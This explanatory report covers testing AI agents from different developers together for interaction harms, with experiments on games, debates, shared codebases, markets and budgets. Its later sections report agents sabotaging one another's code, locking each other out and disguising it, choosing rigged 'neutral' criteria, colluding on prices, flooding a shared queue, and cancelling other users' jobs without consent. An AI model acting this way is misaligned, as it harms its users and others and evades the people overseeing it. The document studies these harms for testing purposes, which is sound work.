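# Testing AI models from different developers for harmful interactions before deployment

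## How two AI agents that are safe alone can cause harm together

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained AI system to carry out a task over many steps, such as looking things up, sending messages, placing orders or changing code. Companies increasingly let their agents deal with agents that other companies run. Some harms arise only when agents interact, so testing each agent alone will not find them. Interaction testing means running agents from different sources together before deployment to look for these harms. Medicine has a similar problem with drugs that are safe alone but dangerous in combination, and software engineering has one with settings that fail only together. Both fields have decades of practice in testing for such problems, while AI developers have very little.

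Even simple software can cause this problem. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91. Eisen checked the page daily until he found the pattern, which he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's, so both prices kept rising. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath noticed. The next day profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook's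 soon followed it down to $134.97.

If bordeebook's copy costs P dollars, profnath's next price is 0.9983 × P, and bordeebook's next price is 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P, or about 1.268 × P. Each cycle therefore raises the price by nearly 27%. At one cycle a day, the price doubles about every three days, and a book that starts at $134.97 passes $23.7 million after 51 cycles, or about seven weeks.

Either rule is ordinary commerce on its own. Eisen guesses that profnath had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller, while bordeebook did not have it, counted on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to cover buying a copy from someone else. If each program were tested separately against a shop that charges a fixed $100, profnath's price would go to $99.83 and bordeebook's to $127.06. Neither price would move after that, so a tester could run the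 trial for a year and pass both programs.

As Eisen points out, neither program had a check for absurd prices. This was a design flaw, and a ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb, which suggests that one side can sometimes fix a problem that takes two to produce. But a developer who saw only the trial against the fixed-price shop would have no reason to add a ceiling.

Interactions between automated systems can do much more harm than producing an absurd price on a web page. In the 2010 flash crash, US share prices plunged for about 15 minutes, partly because high-frequency trading programs reacted to one another in an escalating spiral. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) puts the cost at about $1 trillion.

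### Models, agents and the companies behind them

A *model* is a trained AI system, such as one version of Claude, GPT or Gemini, before anyone gives it tools and a task. The company that trains it is the *developer*. An *agent* is a model plus the software, tools and instructions that let it act over many steps. The *deployer* is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work, and may be a bank or a shop that has never trained a model. An agent's *counterparty* is another agent that it interacts with but does not control. The two booksellers were deployers, and their programs were each other's counterparties, though the programs used simple rules instead of a model.

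*Self-play* tests a model against copies of itself, while *cross-play* tests different models together. The pricing rules show why the difference matters. When profnath's rule runs against a copy of itself, the price falls by about a third of one per cent per cycle and takes some 200 cycles to halve. When bordeebook's rule runs against its own copy, the price rises by 61% per cycle, faster than it did in reality. Self-play would have exposed the problem with bordeebook's rule but largely cleared profnath's, even though the actual price rise came from the two rules interacting.

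Agents from different companies already interact, mostly in routine business operations. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), more than 150 organisations support Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google created so that agents can exchange messages and hand each other tasks. Companies use it in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains that A2A appeals to businesses because they can mix agents from different providers without building every connection themselves. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a hypothetical restaurant that needs ingredients quickly, so its agent gets prices and delivery times from suppliers' agents and places the order.

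PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts, and its *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) covers a payment service for transactions between agents. The Agentic AI Foundation now maintains the Agent2Agent standard, and its description, *Agent2Agent (A2A)*, lists as an advantage that organisations can connect their agents without sharing how those agents work internally. This helps organisations protect trade secrets, but it makes testing harder because a deployer may never learn which model the other party's agent uses.

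### When a harm counts as an interaction harm

An *interaction harm* is harm that occurs more often when agents interact than we would expect from their separate behaviour. Two agents that each fail occasionally on their own will also fail occasionally together, without the interaction being the cause. The difficulty is working out how much harm to expect.

In a hypothetical trial, testers use two simple, well-understood agents as a reference seller and a reference buyer, and count the runs in which the buyer pays for goods that the seller misdescribed. They then swap in a new seller, A, and a new buyer, B.

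| Seller | Buyer | Harmful runs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| reference | reference | 2 |
| A | reference | 6 |
| reference | B | 8 |
| A | B | 20 |

A alone raises the number of harmful runs from 2 to 6, B alone raises it to 8, and the pair raises it to 20. If separate risks add, the expected number for the pair is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12, and the 8 runs above that are interaction harm. If separate risks multiply, A triples the rate and B quadruples it, so the expected number is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The observed 20 is below that, so there is no interaction harm. In general, if r₀ is the reference rate and r_A and r_B are the rates with one new agent, adding predicts r_A + r_B − r₀ and multiplying predicts r_A × r_B ÷ r₀.

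Both baselines are reasonable in some cases. Adding makes sense when each agent has its own separate way of causing the harm, and multiplying makes sense when the harm needs a step from each agent. For example, if the reference seller misdescribes goods in 2% of runs and the reference buyer misses 10% of misdescriptions, harm occurs in 2 of every 1,000 runs. If seller A misdescribes goods in 6% of runs, the rate with the reference buyer is 6 in 1,000. If buyer B misses 40% of misdescriptions, the rate with the reference seller is 8 in 1,000. Seller A and buyer B together should produce harm in 24 of every 1,000 runs, even though neither behaves differently than it did when tested separately.

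Epidemiologists have had the same dispute about asbestos and smoking. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* gives figures from a 1979 study of US insulation workers, in which smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 10.85, asbestos by 5.17, and the two together by 53. An additive model predicts a joint risk of about 15, and a multiplicative model about 56. The interaction therefore accounts for most of the risk on the additive scale (38 of the 53 units), but there is no excess risk on the multiplicative scale. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, found much smaller risks but a similar pattern. In its case-control studies, which compare patients with people who do not have the disease, the joint risk was 8.70, above the additive prediction of 6.35 and a little below the multiplicative prediction of 9.6.

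The additive baseline is usually the better guide for deciding whether to let two agents interact, because it gives the number of extra harmful runs. It also works when the separate rates are zero, as they were for the pricing rules against a fixed-price shop, whereas the multiplicative formula would divide by zero. The multiplicative baseline is better for finding out whether the agents do something new together. Readers can calculate both baselines if the tester publishes all four rates.

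*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses a different criterion, calling a system's behaviour emergent when it can't be deduced or explained from the behaviour of the individual components. The book spiral arguably doesn't meet this criterion, since anyone who knows both factors can multiply them, even though the trials against a fixed price didn't reveal it. *HARP* (2026) proposes a different kind of ratio. Researchers disturb one part of a system of agents, then divide the harm across the whole system by the harm from that part. This measures how far a known fault spreads, but not whether two undisturbed agents would have caused harm by themselves.

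### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The best-known warning about such harms is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025), written by 44 researchers, including staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It says that today's AI systems "are developed and tested in isolation", although they will soon interact. It argues that agents can each serve their own users faithfully and still produce a bad result together, because users want different things and because errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across many. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) makes the same criticism of the usual safety methods, which govern how one copy of a model responds to one input. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates the risks that arise between one agent and its tools or memory, which a single-agent test can at least reach, from those that arise between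 agents.

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is failure between agents with the same goal. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to pull right for emergency vehicles, as US drivers do, and another to pull left, following Indian conventions. The original models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes (5%), while the specialised pair failed in 31 (77.5%). Two US-trained models would presumably have managed, since both pull the same way, and so would two Indian-trained ones, so self-play would miss this fault. However, the researchers created this conflict deliberately, so their result shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often models on the market have conflicting conventions.

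*Conflict* covers agents whose goals differ but who could all gain by cooperating. It includes any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. For example, one automated assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later is a nuisance, but a thousand of them would leave the restaurants fully booked but empty. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a test in which agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a pollution allowance. Of the 15 language models tested, even the most advanced sustained the shared resource in only 54% of cases.

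*Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, and it can cause harm in markets. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. A study of the change found that margins rose by 9% in markets with more than one station and by 28% in markets with exactly two. This is the only one of the three examples that comes from real trade, though the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred collusion from the margins. Hammond and colleagues also mention the fly book in a footnote on collusion, as an amusing and fortunately harmless case. "Feedback loop", a term from their separate list of risk factors, describes it better, since neither seller stood to gain from a price that no one would pay.

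The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the warning, acknowledged in its summary, *New Report*, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. SIPRI observed in 2025 that no framework required or even enabled laboratories to test how their agents behave with one another.

### How many combinations there are

Suppose a developer wants to test every pair and triple of models. Twenty models make 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6 = 1,140 triples. But old versions stay in use after new ones appear. If each model has three versions in use, there are 60 to test, which make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. Tripling the number to test multiplies the pairs by about nine and the triples by about 30. One more release then adds 60 pairs and 1,770 triples.

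The count of 1,770 pairs covers models without tools or instructions, but deployed agents have both. If each agent can have any of five sets of tools, and each pair can face any of ten tasks, there are 442,500 different trials. Instructions vary even more than tools because every deployer writes its own.

Each trial also takes many runs, because the same agents can act differently in the same situation. In the made-up sale above, with 1,000 runs for each of the four pairings, the excess of 8 harmful runs has a standard error of about 6, so chance could easily explain it. With 10,000 runs each, the excess would be 80 and the standard error about 19, which is convincing. But running each of the 442,500 trials 10,000 times would take more than four billion runs.

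Nobody would really test every pair, and it isn't necessary. Many of the pairs will never meet, and versions of the same model may behave so much alike that one can stand in for the others. Gross failures also show up quickly. The driving models blocked the road so often that 40 scenes were enough to reveal the problem. But choosing which pairs to skip is hard, because it takes some knowledge of how models from different developers actually behave towards one another.

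## Experiments that pair models from different developers

The easiest way to learn how a model treats other agents would be to run it against itself. The 60 models in the earlier count would need 60 such tests instead of 1,770, and no developer would have to involve a rival. But this works only if a model's behavior against itself (self-play) predicts its behavior against other models (cross-play). Researchers compared the two several times in 2026, mostly in games. Games are further from real use than experiments in shared workplaces and markets, but they let researchers count every choice. Self-play often failed to predict cross-play, although in one striking case a short calculation explains why.

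### What a cooperative model does when it meets a defector

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. This makes the game a simple example of what Hammond and colleagues call conflict.

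Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, ran 50-round versions of this game and three others on four open models. Two were versions of Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size), and two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 32 billion and 72 billion. Each model played itself, and also played every other model in both seats (12 ordered pairings), with at least ten runs of each. The score in the table is 2 when both players cooperate in every round and 0 when both always defect.

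| First player | vs Llama 8B | vs Llama 70B | vs Qwen 32B | vs Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Llama 70B | 0.07 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.09 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.07 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In this cross-play matrix, the diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the self-play results, and every other cell shows two different models playing each other. Over the 50 rounds, two models that always cooperate would earn 150 points each, while two that always defect would earn 50. In self-play, the three larger models cooperate in every round of every run. But Qwen 72B's score against the small Llama allows for cooperation in only about three rounds, which testing Qwen 72B only against itself would not reveal.

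This happens because the small Llama defects almost every time and the larger models defect in response. Self-play could not reveal this because a model that always cooperates never meets a defector when it plays itself.

The results are weak evidence about agents in use today. The models date from 2024, and four of the 12 pairings are between two models from the same developer. Cooperation also depends on the game's wording. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the game's name and presented it as a neutral task, but kept the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", the small Llama's cooperation in self-play rose from 2% to 51%, while the larger models still cooperated in every round. The larger models' cooperation fell, to between 36% and 52%, only when the options were renamed "Circle" and "Square". Asking the models to reason before choosing also weakened the cross-play pattern.

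In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) avoided the wording problem by labelling the options with neutral letters. He ran 51,906 trials with 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In the ten games about cooperation, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but these two models faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies. The nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, such as "tit-for-tat", which copies the other player's last move. The study therefore did not test how the frontier models treat one another.

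His cross-play matrix covers all 120 pairs of the 16 cheaper models in the prisoner's dilemma. As in the smaller study, cooperative models cooperated less when they played against defectors. Most of the 16 cooperated with copies of themselves about as often as they did with other models on average, or more often. A developer relying on self-play would therefore usually have been too optimistic about how often its model would cooperate with others.

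Affonso also measured how often each model cooperates just after the other player has cooperated, and just after it has defected. These two rates are more useful than an overall average. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini have similar averages, 56.8% and 50.3%, but after a defection, Gemini 3 Flash cooperates 0.3% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 18.3%. After cooperation, the rates are 83.6% and 67.2%. Against a partner that cooperates in 1.5% of rounds, as GPT-5 Nano does, Gemini 3 Flash should cooperate about 0.015 × 83.6 + 0.985 × 0.3 ≈ 2% of the time after the first round, and GPT-4o Mini about 19%. These predictions are rough, since the rates combine ten games and many opponents. But a tester could use the same method to forecast how two models would interact from separate tests of each, provided that those tests include partners that behave badly.

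Such forecasts go out of date quickly. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3% of rounds, but its successor GPT-5 Mini cooperated in only 6.3%. Cooperation rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Upgrading an agent may therefore change how every counterparty behaves towards it.

### What a cross-play matrix can hide

Each row shows how one model's results change with its partner, and each column shows how different models perform with the same partner. A row that is low throughout suggests that the model itself is the problem. A single low cell in an otherwise high row and column suggests that the problem is specific to that pairing.

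The order of the players can also matter. In one game that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used, the players want to choose the same event but prefer different ones. In 11 of the 12 pairings, they settled mostly or entirely on the first player's favourite, regardless of which model was the first player. That event was also listed first, so the advantage could come from either the player order or the list order. Reporting only one order in a matrix would make this advantage look like a property of the model.

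Averages can also obscure one model's losses. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The larger models chose each option about half the time, which looks like ideal play, but they switched back and forth in step, and the first player gained up to 64 points over 50 rounds. A deployer would want to see each model's payoff as well as the summary score.

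Many cells also have few trials. Affonso's matrix has five per pair. A model's cooperation rate often has a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points across all its games and opponents. If trials within a cell vary that much, a five-trial average has a standard error of about 16 points. Large blocks of the matrix can still be informative, but a single unusual cell is weak evidence.

Finally, the row labels usually name models, but the experiments ran agents, which are models plus the software that runs them. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) compared two models in the board games Splendor and 7 Wonders, keeping the opponents fixed and changing the software. With one program, DSV4-Flash scored 58.3% and Qwen3.8-Flash scored 33.3%. With another, DSV4-Flash again scored 58.3%, but Qwen3.8-Flash scored 63.9%. There were only 72 matches, so the reversal could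 be chance, but it is a reason to record the software along with the model.

### Conversations in which models pick up each other's habits

Agents that negotiate or plan together can influence each other gradually through the text they exchange. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied this in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. They ran self-play debates and 17 mixed pairings drawn from seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, with similar texts having similar lists, and compared where the debates ended.

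In self-play, each model tended to finish in its own region, whatever the topic. In mixed debates, the two models usually finished closer together. Ko and Geiping measure this as

contraction = 1 − (distance between the endpoints in the mixed debate ÷ distance between the self-play endpoints).

Mixed debates closed an average of 23.6% of the distance between the models' self-play endpoints, so endpoints 10 units apart in self-play would end up about 7.6 apart. The amount varied widely between pairs. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both from OpenAI, closed 68% of the distance, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved very slightly apart.

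The models also influenced each other unequally. On average, Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way from its own self-play endpoint towards its partner's, the least of any model. Its partners moved further towards it than it moved towards them, though the difference was very small for Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, 67% of the way, but it appears in only one of the 17 pairings, so it seems premature to call it especially easy to influence.

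Some of these movements correspond to visible habits. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. Partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. None of this is harmful in itself. It is more worrying for a deployer that GPT agents told to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it during the debate. A negotiating agent that did this could concede its user's position without any single reply looking wrong.

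Ko and Geiping argue that a tester could not predict the mixed debate by averaging the two self-play debates. Besides moving towards their partners, models moved sideways by about 0.8 times the distance between the two self-play endpoints. That figure probably overstates the partner's effect, because repeating a self-play debate would also produce a somewhat different ending, and with 384 dimensions almost any random change is mostly sideways. It would be more useful to compare the figure with the sideways movement between repeats of the same self-play debate.

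### Separating the pair from the two models

Another large gap between self-play and cross-play comes from Werewolves, a party game in which a few players, the werewolves, secretly form a hostile team and the villagers try to identify them and vote them out. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) includes it among 22 social games. Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 4,588 games in a tournament without self-play, which the researchers ran separately. In Werewolves, one model controls all the players on a team. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against other models but only 37% against GPT-5-mini's villagers.

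Self-play win rates look useless for comparing how well these models deceive, because they depend on how well each model plays both sides. Google's Gemma 3 12B won 90% of its self-play games as the werewolves, and someone who saw only those results would think it far better at deception than GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini is also an excellent villager, so its werewolves face strong opponents in self-play.

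He and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of their games against other models. Werewolves won 56% of all 270 games. Without the 54 games that involved GPT-5-mini, werewolves won about 58% of the games between the other models.

| Werewolves | Villagers | Werewolves win |
|---|---|---|
| other models | other models | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | other models | 89% |
| other models | GPT-5-mini | 4% |
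| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 37% |

Using GPT-5-mini as the werewolves raises the werewolves' win rate by 31 percentage points, and using it as the villagers lowers that rate by 54. If these effects simply add, GPT-5-mini werewolves should win 58 + 31 − 54 = 35% of games against GPT-5-mini villagers. They won 37%, so the interaction effect is 2 points, with a standard error of about 10. The drop from 89% to 37% is real, but the two separate effects are enough to explain it, without any special effect from GPT-5-mini playing against itself.

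The multiplicative baseline used earlier for rare harms doesn't work well for win rates because its prediction depends on which side's win rates we multiply. Using werewolf win rates, it predicts that the werewolves win about 6% of games, but using villager win rates, it predicts that they win about 75%. Multiplying odds gives the same answer for either side. The odds of a werewolf win are 1.4 to 1 among the other models, 8 to 1 with GPT-5-mini as werewolves and 1 to 26 against it as villagers. The prediction is 8 × (1 ÷ 26) ÷ 1.4 = 0.22, or a win rate of 18%. The observed rate is higher, at 37%, but two of the four rates are based on 27 games each, and the werewolves won only one game in one of those sets. Chance could easily account for the difference.

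This distinction affects how many tests are necessary. If single-model effects explain nearly everything, a developer can test each new model against a small common panel and calculate the results for other pairs. Only true interaction effects require testing the particular pair. Work by He and colleagues offers some support for relying on a panel. They rated models with the Elo system from chess, which assumes that the result depends only on the difference between two players' ratings. Across 18 competitive games, the ratings predicted a model's win rate to within 2 percentage points in 21 of 25 comparisons with groups of stronger, similar or weaker opponents.

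That is good evidence against large, widespread interaction effects on who wins, at least for these ten models, most of which are small. It's weaker evidence about safety, because safety testers want to find any pair that goes badly wrong in even one game, and averaging over 18 games and several opponents would hide it. Even the single-model effects depend on the setting. When He and colleagues removed the discussion phase from Werewolves, the win rate of GPT-5-mini's villagers fell from 96% to 30%.

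When agents choose whom to interact with, the baseline has to account for how often they would interact by chance. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, simulated social networks whose members ran on different models. They compared how often one model's agents commented on another's posts with how often they would under random mixing. A score of +0.4 means 40% more comments than expected. Their main analysis used 190 runs and 119,135 comment links, a rough indication of how much data is needed to measure effects for particular pairs.

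### When different models work well together

The evidence is more encouraging when the agents share a goal. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to earn a team score of at most 25. Earlier programs that learned the game by trial and error scored about 24 with copies of themselves but did much worse with unfamiliar partners, probably because they had developed private signals during training.

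A team that mixes language models from different developers does not always do worse than its weaker member does in self-play, where every player is a copy of the same model. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) combined one copy of xAI's Grok-3-mini with one to four copies of OpenAI's o4-mini. Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points in self-play and o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, so in this case the self-play scores gave the right range for mixed teams. Adding Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points even when it took only a fifth of the turns. Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models, which newer ones have since replaced.

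Self-play can even overstate how badly agents coordinate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of a model do well when they need to make the same choice but often fail when they need to make different ones, because identical reasoning gives them no way to break the tie. For example, two copies that have to divide two jobs may both take the first one. Agents from different developers might avoid that clash because they reason differently, but this experiment used only self-play, so it did not test this.

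*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026) reports the clearest cross-play result on frontier models. Researchers had AI systems write programs to play cooperative games, then paired programs from different systems. Each model supplied six programs, and each pairing of programs played 1,024 games. In the kitchen game Overcooked V2 and the card game Yokai, the best results across models came from pairing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Some other pairings did worse than self-play. The design also distinguishes between a program playing an exact copy of itself and a program playing a different one by the same model, both of which are often called self-play. The second is a fairer comparison because exact copies share every arbitrary choice.

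These results suggest that more capable models are easier to combine, at least when all parties benefit from the same outcome. They don't show how GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 would behave as live agents for a buyer and a seller, because the programs' strategies were fixed before they interacted and neither program could gain at the other's expense.

Recent evidence on how models behave when their interests conflict comes mostly from testing one model at a time. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. For the player who wants to match, the game-theoretic strategy is to choose each option half the time, however large their own prize. When that prize was largest, the models chose the option attached to it in 95% to 99.7% of replies. A random-number tool helped,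 but most of the models remained predictable enough for an opponent to exploit. Foster told the models only that they faced "another participant", and there was no second agent. Only pairing models from different developers can show whether one would notice the other's pattern and exploit it.

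## Experiments in which agents share a codebase, a market or a budget

Agents in a shared workplace can undo each other's work, spend a common budget, overlook messages or leave jobs for each other, while agents in a game can only choose among the moves the rules allow. Researchers ran several shared-workplace experiments in 2026. In some of them, a single agent also did the same work as the group, which shows whether testing one agent would have revealed the problem.

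### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The most hostile behaviour appears in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Researchers gave three copies of one Claude model access to the same Python backend (the part of an online service that runs on a server) and told each copy to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, no copy had any information about the others. Researchers did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

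Every model soon assumed the others' changes were deliberate obstruction. The agents sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, and some disguised what they were doing. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one agent gave up, and some in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or never settled. Mythos 5, a much more capable model, reached a truce in 98% of its runs.

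That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs, one agent locked the others out, later reversed this, and only then agreed to a truce. In several others, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one of these, the agent assigned Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers conceded, so two of the three users did not get what they had asked for. The users' instructions were incompatible, so the best outcome was probably for the agents to stop and ask a person, as they did in many of the runs that ended well.

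A test of one agent would have missed all of this, because each assignment was ordinary and a lone agent would have met no resistance. A tester could write a script that plays an uncooperative colleague, and Anthropic did something similar in another experiment. One agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A script can therefore reveal gullibility with little effort, but it does not escalate sabotage as the three live agents did.

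Because the experiment used three copies of Mythos 5, each copy met only partners as willing to make peace as it was. The 98% result may be a poor guide to how Mythos 5 would act against a model that refuses a truce.

Even agents with a common goal had trouble sharing code. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together in 12 hours. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were accepted because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent stayed out of the others' files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. A tester who looked only at the acceptance rate would have thought that all three newer models had learned to work together.

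### A flooded queue and matching prices

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million requests it received.

An agent can sensibly try to get a slot by asking more often than the others. When every agent does this, none gets ahead and the requests overload the system. An agent tested alone has no rivals, so it might never show this habit. As with the two booksellers' programs, a simple limit on one side would have helped, in this case a limit on how often an agent may ask.

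Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, with each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

Anthropic calls both results collusion, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because competition also pushes sellers with equal costs towards the same price. The important measure is how far the shared price stays above the competitive level.

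Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measured price collusion between agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Two agents told to value long-run profit settled on prices about 22% above the competitive price without exchanging messages. Two told to value only immediate profit charged roughly the competitive price.

In a preliminary test, an agent setting prices for a seller with no competitors came within 5% of the theoretical best price. A developer testing a pricing agent alone would hope for this result. The same skill becomes harmful when two sellers who should be competing both use it to keep prices high.

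### One agent per user, or one agent for everyone

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) centred their experiment on comparing one agent with several. They wrote 77 scenarios in which several people want something from a resource that can't satisfy them all, and they are releasing 74 of them as a benchmark called MAMUBench. In some runs, a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In others, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. In a third arrangement, the separate agents could not message one another.

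The scenarios came from four environments. In the first, researchers' jobs share a single overnight computing budget. In the second, programmers need their changes tested and merged before a release deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic has to move routine patients' appointments to make room for urgent patients. In the fourth, one person in a group order or booking has a particular request, such as eating early because of medication.

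The table gives results for two Claude models. The budget and release figures are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time, counting only cases where the displaced patient also got a new one. The group order figures are the share of runs that honoured the request.

| Environment | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
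|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Group order | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

The coordinator did better every time. Its runs are in effect single-agent tests in the same setting, and someone who saw only those runs would have expected Opus 5 to achieve about twice as much with the computing budget as its team did. But the coordinator is more useful as a comparison than as a practical alternative, because it sees and can act on every request, and people who use different companies' agents usually can't hand everything to one agent.

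The causes differed between environments. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. With the group order, timing was a large part of the problem. The agent that placed the order received the request in at least 94% of completed orders, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model. Agents that had the request in view honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for the rest.

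In the clinic, agents often had information they did not use. When the facts arrived over several calls, Opus 5 agents failed to book some patients. In 80% of those cases, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end of the run. Anthropic found a similar weakness in a simpler test, in which four agents chose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of runs, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance.

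Paliskara and colleagues found fixes for each environment, but few of them worked in the others. With four or eight users, the computing-budget teams outperformed the coordinator when they had a leader instructed to rank jobs by value. For group orders, letting only a leader check out made almost no difference. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages worked better. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 73% succeeded with this check and 45% succeeded with no change, so the check accounted for only part of the improvement.

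In the clinic experiment, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. This suggests that much of the team's original gap with the coordinator came from poor judgement about what to do, which is easier to correct than an inability to coordinate. The coordinator never received those instructions, so the result doesn't show that a team is better than one agent.

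The experiment covered five models, two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. Each team consisted of copies of one model, so no team mixed developers, but the models' behavior differed in a way that matters for mixed teams. When agents shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

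Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a tester who looked only at the group's score would have missed behavior that users would object to. In a mixed team, an Opus 5 agent might share a budget with agents that cancel its user's jobs several times a night. We can't tell from either model's results with its own copies whether the Opus 5 agent would give way, negotiate or start cancelling jobs too.

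### When no agent is responsible for the whole

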